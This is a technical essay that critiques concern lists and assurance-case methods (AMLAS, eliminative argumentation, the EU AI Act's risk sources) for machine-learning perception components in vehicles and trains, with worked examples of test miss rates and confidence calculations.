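Standards for conventional safety software rely on a similar argument without writing it down. They contain tables of measures, and a team has to apply more of them the more a function matters to safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that an auditor can check that the team applied the measures, but the standards don't explain why the measures are enough for safety or state how effective the software measures have to be. Adler and Klaes want teams to write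 out the argument for each system, including the case that it is complete. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds that classical safety cases presuppose an analysis of all hazards. AI developers can hardly assume they have such an analysis if they discover some of a model's behaviour only after training.

### Completeness over symptoms and over causes

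It is easy to write a complete list of concerns. "The network gives a wrong output" covers every error that a network can make, and so does the pair "errors on familiar inputs" and "errors on unfamiliar inputs". But readers learn nothing from either list, because showing that its concerns have been resolved is the same task as showing that the network is safe.

"Unreliability in corner cases", one of the 24 entries on the Siemens list, works partly in this way. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a car with its high beams on, in fog, on a rainy day with ice on the road, while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. All of this is within the ODD, but a dataset that represents normal driving is unlikely to contain the combination. If a detector failed there, people would call it a corner case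 and the failure would count as covered by the list, even though the entry would have given nobody a reason to record oncoming traffic in fog.

The claim by Sämann and colleagues that their list of five missing properties is comprehensive gets some of its plausibility from similarly broad entries.

Entries about causes are more informative than entries about symptoms. A developer who reads "The training data contain few people under umbrellas" knows which pictures to collect. But it is much harder to show that a list of causes is complete, since one cause that nobody has thought of is enough to make it incomplete. A detector's output format limits the possible symptoms to boxes that are missing, superfluous, in the wrong place, or have the wrong label or confidence, whereas no format limits what can be wrong with a dataset.

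A mixed list makes this difference hard to see. The team can point to the entry on corner cases if an assessor doubts that the list is complete, and to the entry on labels if the assessor doubts that it is specific, but neither entry resolves both doubts.

### What a tick stands for

Marking a symptom as covered can hide an untreated cause, particularly when the cause has also damaged the test. Suppose the annotators had no rule for wheelchair users and left them unlabelled in both the training and the test images. The team then tests the detector on images of rare situations, which show 2,000 people, 100 of them in wheelchairs. The detector has learned to ignore wheelchair users and misses all 100, along with 10 of the others, but the test counts only those 10 as misses because the wheelchair users have no labels.

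| | Missed | Total | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with labels | 10 | 1,900 | 0.5% |
| Everyone in the images | 110 | 2,000 | 5.5% |

If the limit is 1%, the team will mark "unreliability in corner cases" as covered, although the true rate is more than five times the limit. Most concern lists also have an entry on labels, and a good check under that entry would expose the fault. Until someone makes that check, the list will wrongly show the corner-case concern as covered.

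Inspectors can find labelling errors by comparing labels with their images, and a large enough random sample puts an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. They can't check "incomprehensibility" this way. A deep network is usually about as hard to understand at the end of a project as at the beginning, so the team can only argue that its other evidence is good enough despite the opacity. That argument may well be right, but it doesn't make the network easier to understand. To rule out the concern about unknown predictions in rare cases, the team would have to know what the network predicts in all of those cases.

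Some obstacles to assessment are easier to rule out. For example, a team can search the test set for near-copies of training images and show that it contains none. But a tick for this concern means that the test score is trustworthy, even if it is terrible, whereas a tick for robustness means that the score is good.

The different meanings make it hard to combine what remains of each concern. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, the network misses 0.5% of pedestrians in noisy images, and 3% of the test images are near-copies. Adding these to get 4.5% is meaningless because they are percentages of different things. To add risks, the team has to express each one as a rate of dangerous errors, as Burton's approach requires, and near-copies in a test set cause no such errors.

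Bloomfield and colleagues get around the problem of units by adding doubts. The doubt about a claim is one minus the confidence that it is true, and by default the doubt about the whole is the sum of the doubts about its parts and about the sideclaim:

d = d₀ + d₁ + … + dₙ

Here d₀ is the doubt that the list is complete. Fourteen entries at 99% confidence each add 0.14 of doubt. If the team is 90% confident that the list is complete, d₀ adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.24, which leaves 76% confidence in the conclusion. Overlapping entries do little harm in this sum, because counting a doubt twice only makes the result more cautious. The numbers are human judgements, though, and d₀ is probably the hardest to judge. Bloomfield and colleagues use these numbers to decide where a case needs more work, not whether to accept it.

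### The track detector on the driverless train

The Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, a method that Schnitzer and colleagues published in 2024, is the most explicit attempt to argue from a list of this kind. It derives evidence for a safety case by "demonstrating the absence" of each concern. A team of safety, AI and domain experts starts from a published list and removes the entries that don't apply, such as those about synthetic data when none is used. The team breaks each remaining concern down into goals and gives every goal at least one "verifiable requirement" that can be checked with a yes or no. For "poor model design choice", the requirement might be that at least *n* independent experts have approved the reasons for the design.

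They demonstrate the method on a network that marks the pixels of a camera image that belong to the railway track. They measure its performance by intersection over union: the area that both the network and the annotator mark as track, divided by the area that at least one of them marks. They work through three concerns, which yield eight goals and ten requirements:

| Concern | Goal | The answer is yes if |
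|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | A sound labelling process | The process follows quality guidelines, and annotators have been tested on them |
| | Checked labels with a known effect | A person has reviewed more than x% of labels, and deliberately corrupted labels change performance by at most a set amount |
| | Automatic detection of errors | Someone has corrected or removed every image that the software flags |
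| Synthetic data | Similar performance on real and synthetic images | The difference is at most a set amount |
| | Similar processing of both | The patterns of activity inside the network differ by at most a set amount |
| Lack of robustness | Attacks are irrelevant | Experts approve an argument to that effect |
| | Robustness in the conditions named in the ODD | Performance reaches a threshold in every condition |
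| | No unknown weaknesses | Performance reaches a threshold on images from a search for new weaknesses |

The breakdown is useful because it turns vague concerns into specific tasks. For example, a team that has to write labelling guidelines will discover that one annotator might label only the metal rails while another labels the whole track bed. The robustness goals list dust, droplets, bad light, sensor noise and partly hidden tracks, where the original entry was just "robustness".

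But "absent" means something different in each group of rows. For labels, it means that few are wrong or that the wrong ones make little difference, and for attacks, it means that nobody is expected to attempt one. The experiment with corrupted labels measures two specially trained copies of the network, and Schnitzer and colleagues note that the result applies to the real network only if the training setup is the same.

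The requirement for synthetic data has a gap that the yes-or-no form makes easy to overlook. It limits the difference

|P(real) − P(synthetic)| ≤ ε

where P is the performance on each set of images. Like the noise test for pedestrian detectors, it lets a poor detector pass: a score of 0.4 on both sets is enough, while 0.95 on real images and 0.85 on synthetic ones may not be. The team also needs real images for the comparison, though people turn to synthetic data largely because real images of dangerous situations, such as accidents, are scarce. A small difference on ordinary scenes is weak evidence about the scenes for which the team needed the simulator.

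The last row repeats the completeness claim within a single entry. Its goal is that there are no unknown weaknesses, but its requirement tests the network on images that the search has produced, and any weakness the search has found is already known. Passing the test shows that the network copes with what the searchers found. How much they missed depends on how well they searched.

Schnitzer and colleagues concede that it is hard to assert that the list of robustness conditions is complete, which is why they added the search. They do not claim that their metrics are enough to show that the concerns are absent, and they warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create false confidence in the safety of the whole train. The paper gives no threshold values and no measurements of the detector, so it shows how to set up the argument but not that the argument succeeds.

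Their discussion section goes further, stating that addressing the concerns does not provide an estimate of the probability that the system will cause harm, and that breaking a concern into goals may lose part of its meaning. They regard the method as one component of a safety case, which mainly strengthens confidence that the team has managed the problems specific to AI. In effect, they give up the combination step. This is a reasonable use of a concern list, but it is much weaker than the argument by enumeration, and a reader who remembers only the phrase about absence could easily mistake it for the stronger argument.

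### Forty risk sources from the EU AI Act

A law might seem a better basis for a complete list of concerns than engineers' experience. The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't list the technical problems behind those requirements. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) tried to extract these problems in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*.

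They split the relevant articles into single obligations, using the numbering of the text and words such as "shall" and "must". This gave 111 candidates. They removed, among others, permissions and duties that fall on the European Commission, which left 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted them:

| What the requirement is about | Requirements | Share | Agreement (Fleiss' κ) |
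|---|---|---|---|
| A risk source specific to AI | 27 | 31% | 0.61 |
| A process, such as risk management | 40 | 46% | 0.66 |
| Documentation | 20 | 23% | 0.73 |

Fleiss' κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.69 for the three-way sorting as a whole. Agreement was lowest on risk sources, where one pair of raters had a Cohen's κ (the two-rater version) of only 0.46. If raters put about 31% of requirements in that category, two of them would agree by chance 57% of the time, and a κ of 0.61 would mean they agreed on roughly five requirements in six.

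That is decent, but the raters had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well enough. All four also worked at the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows that people can apply the instructions consistently, not that the result is right. Lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently.

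The raters also recorded the risk source they saw behind a requirement. They produced 107 labels for 44 requirements, because the team kept the labels even where the vote went to another category. Two researchers then merged the labels into 40 risk sources. The κ values apply to the sorting of the requirements, not to this merging.

The resulting list mixes levels as much as the engineers' lists do. "Inaccurate data labels" is a cause, while "insufficient accuracy" and "lack of robustness" are missing properties. "Insufficient traceability of AI system functioning" is largely an obstacle to assessment. "Harmful data bias" and "harmful model bias" are separate entries, though the first can produce the second. "Unavailability of stopping functionality" is a missing safeguard, and adding a stop button would not change the mistakes the network makes.

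Some entries also contain others. The list includes "vulnerability against cybersecurity-related attacks" as well as "data poisoning" and "model poisoning", which are attacks of that kind. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the list does not capture this hierarchy. They attribute the hierarchy to the law, which states a general principle and then gives particular cases, so the count of 40 partly reflects how legislators write.

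They call the list a minimum set and warn against using it as a compliance checklist, because Article 9 of the Act obliges providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks. Their own results support the warning, since the 27 requirements do not explicitly address distributional shift. A car maker who addressed all 40 entries might still not have considered an oddly shaped delivery van that appears two years after training. Someone could stretch "lack of robustness" to include the van, but that would repeat what was done with corner cases.

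### Arguing by life-cycle stage

The top claim in AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is that the machine learning component satisfies the safety requirements that the engineers of the whole system have allocated to it, in a defined environment. The method doesn't begin with a list of concerns. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a network for pedestrian emergency braking and notes that the full process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues published a journal version of AMLAS, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, in 2025.

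AMLAS keeps causes and properties apart fairly well. Performance and robustness are requirements that the trained network must satisfy, with test results or formal proofs as direct evidence. Labels and the coverage of the training data belong to a separate argument about the data, which connects to the main argument at marked points to increase confidence in it. Hawkins and colleagues state that good data alone cannot guarantee a safe model. Well-checked labels therefore cannot make up for a failed robustness test, a mistake that is easy to make when both are items in the same checklist.

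Obstacles to assessment have places too. To deal with leakage, the people who build the network must not see the final verification data, and the team has to log how it kept the data from them. Interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome. For a system that diagnoses eye disease, for example, testers could show clinicians the system's map of the retina without its diagnosis and check whether they can interpret the map.

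Completeness is still a problem. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the allocated requirements are correct and rely on the safety case for the whole system to show this. They also say that a credible, "let alone complete", set of concrete requirements is very hard to formalise in an open environment. The six stages cover the whole project because every activity belongs to one of them, just as every error occurs on either a familiar or an unfamiliar input. But a team can complete all six stages without considering wheelchairs.

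The guidance includes a calculation for road signs that shows what a more informative kind of completeness would cost. It considers 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden):

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations

A systematic check might reveal that the data contain no image of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain in the early morning, a gap that the term "corner cases" doesn't identify. But one image per combination gives little information about the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the network errs on fewer than 1% of images in each combination, the team would need 299 independent images of each without an error, or about five million images. If someone then points out that the lens can be clean, dusty or wet, the number of combinations triples to 50,568, and a dataset that covered every combination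 no longer does. Hawkins and colleagues accept that completeness is out of reach for most practical systems and ask teams to explain why the remaining gaps don't matter.

### Arguing by removing doubts

Eliminative argumentation starts instead from the reasons for doubting a claim. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) takes up the philosopher Francis Bacon's idea that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that people have eliminated these reasons. It calls them *defeaters* and distinguishes three types by what they attack. Its example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The last column applies the types to the argument that a detector finds pedestrians reliably because it got a good test score.

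| Type | What it attacks | Tweety | The pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | It misses people under umbrellas |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is really a bat | The test labels are wrong |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is too young to fly | Test images are near-copies of training images; the world has changed since the test |

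This accommodates obstacles to assessment better than any concern list does. Leakage now counts as a reason to distrust a good score rather than as a source of wrong outputs. Bad training labels have no row of their own because they explain why the detector might miss somebody. They belong further down, where the team investigates that defeater.

Such a case makes the flaw in the argument by enumeration visible. Goodenough and colleagues analyse the keypad of a medical device. Someone could press two keys at once, misread a marking, or press a key once and have it register twice. The designers deal with all three. The argument then relies on the rule that if they have dealt with every *identified* design error, the keypad won't cause wrong entries. The obvious defeater is that they may not have identified every error. The method requires somebody to write this down, but a table of ticks has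 no row for it.

Writing the doubt down doesn't remove it, though. Bloomfield and colleagues show that eliminative arguments have the same logic as positive ones: refuting the claim "the system is unsafe" is equivalent to proving that it is safe, and the refutation works only if it covers every reason the system could be unsafe. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) says that an eliminative argument identifies "all sources of doubt". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) likewise treats a case as incomplete until the team has dismissed all potential defeaters or accepted them as residual doubts. Showing that a list includes all doubts is as hard as showing that it includes all concerns.

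Counting doubts has the same problem as counting ticks. Goodenough and colleagues write 4|6, read "four out of six", when a team has eliminated four of six doubts. In the keypad example, the two remaining doubts are that the test users or the conditions of use were untypical. They define total confidence as having eliminated every identified doubt, so a team that thinks of one doubt and answers it can report 1|1. Adding and eliminating three easy doubts in the keypad case would turn 4|6 into 7|9 and leave the same two open. Goodenough and colleagues recognize that the total means little and direct attention to the remaining doubts. *Defeater Cards* (2026) also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and calls for teams to record why they dismissed a doubt, so that a reviewer can check the reason.

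Published assurance cases do at least report open doubts. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) surveys six cases and finds an average of 99 defeaters per case. Five of the six report residual defeaters, the doubts that remain open, with between 7 and 37 each. The case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, has 105 defeaters and nine residual ones. These cases are much more detailed than a list of 14 or 24 concerns, which is an advantage, but the detail takes work to write and review.

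The method also doesn't stop people from mixing levels within the doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 defeaters that an AI system generated for two industrial safety cases. One is that a car's adaptive cruise control may not keep a safe distance, because nobody has analysed the inner workings of its learned radar system and its failures may therefore be unpredictable. This is "incomprehensibility" rewritten as a doubt about performance. It doesn't describe any situation in which the car gets too close, and a team could run tests for years without being able to say it had refuted the doubt.

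### Errors that fit no entry

Since neither method can prove that nothing is missing, the sideclaim needs evidence of its own. One source is the errors that happen in service. Investigators could trace each error back to its cause and record whether that cause was already on the list. If 6% of errors had unlisted causes, the chance that 50 independent errors would all have listed ones is

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5%

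Finding listed causes for 50 errors in a row would be fairly good evidence that the list covers at least 94% of the errors now occurring. That figure would depend on the investigations being accurate, and it would not be evidence about next year's vehicles. It would also depend on keeping causes separate from symptoms and desired properties. If investigators could file an error under "unreliability in corner cases", all 50 would fit the list even if the team had thought of none of their causes.
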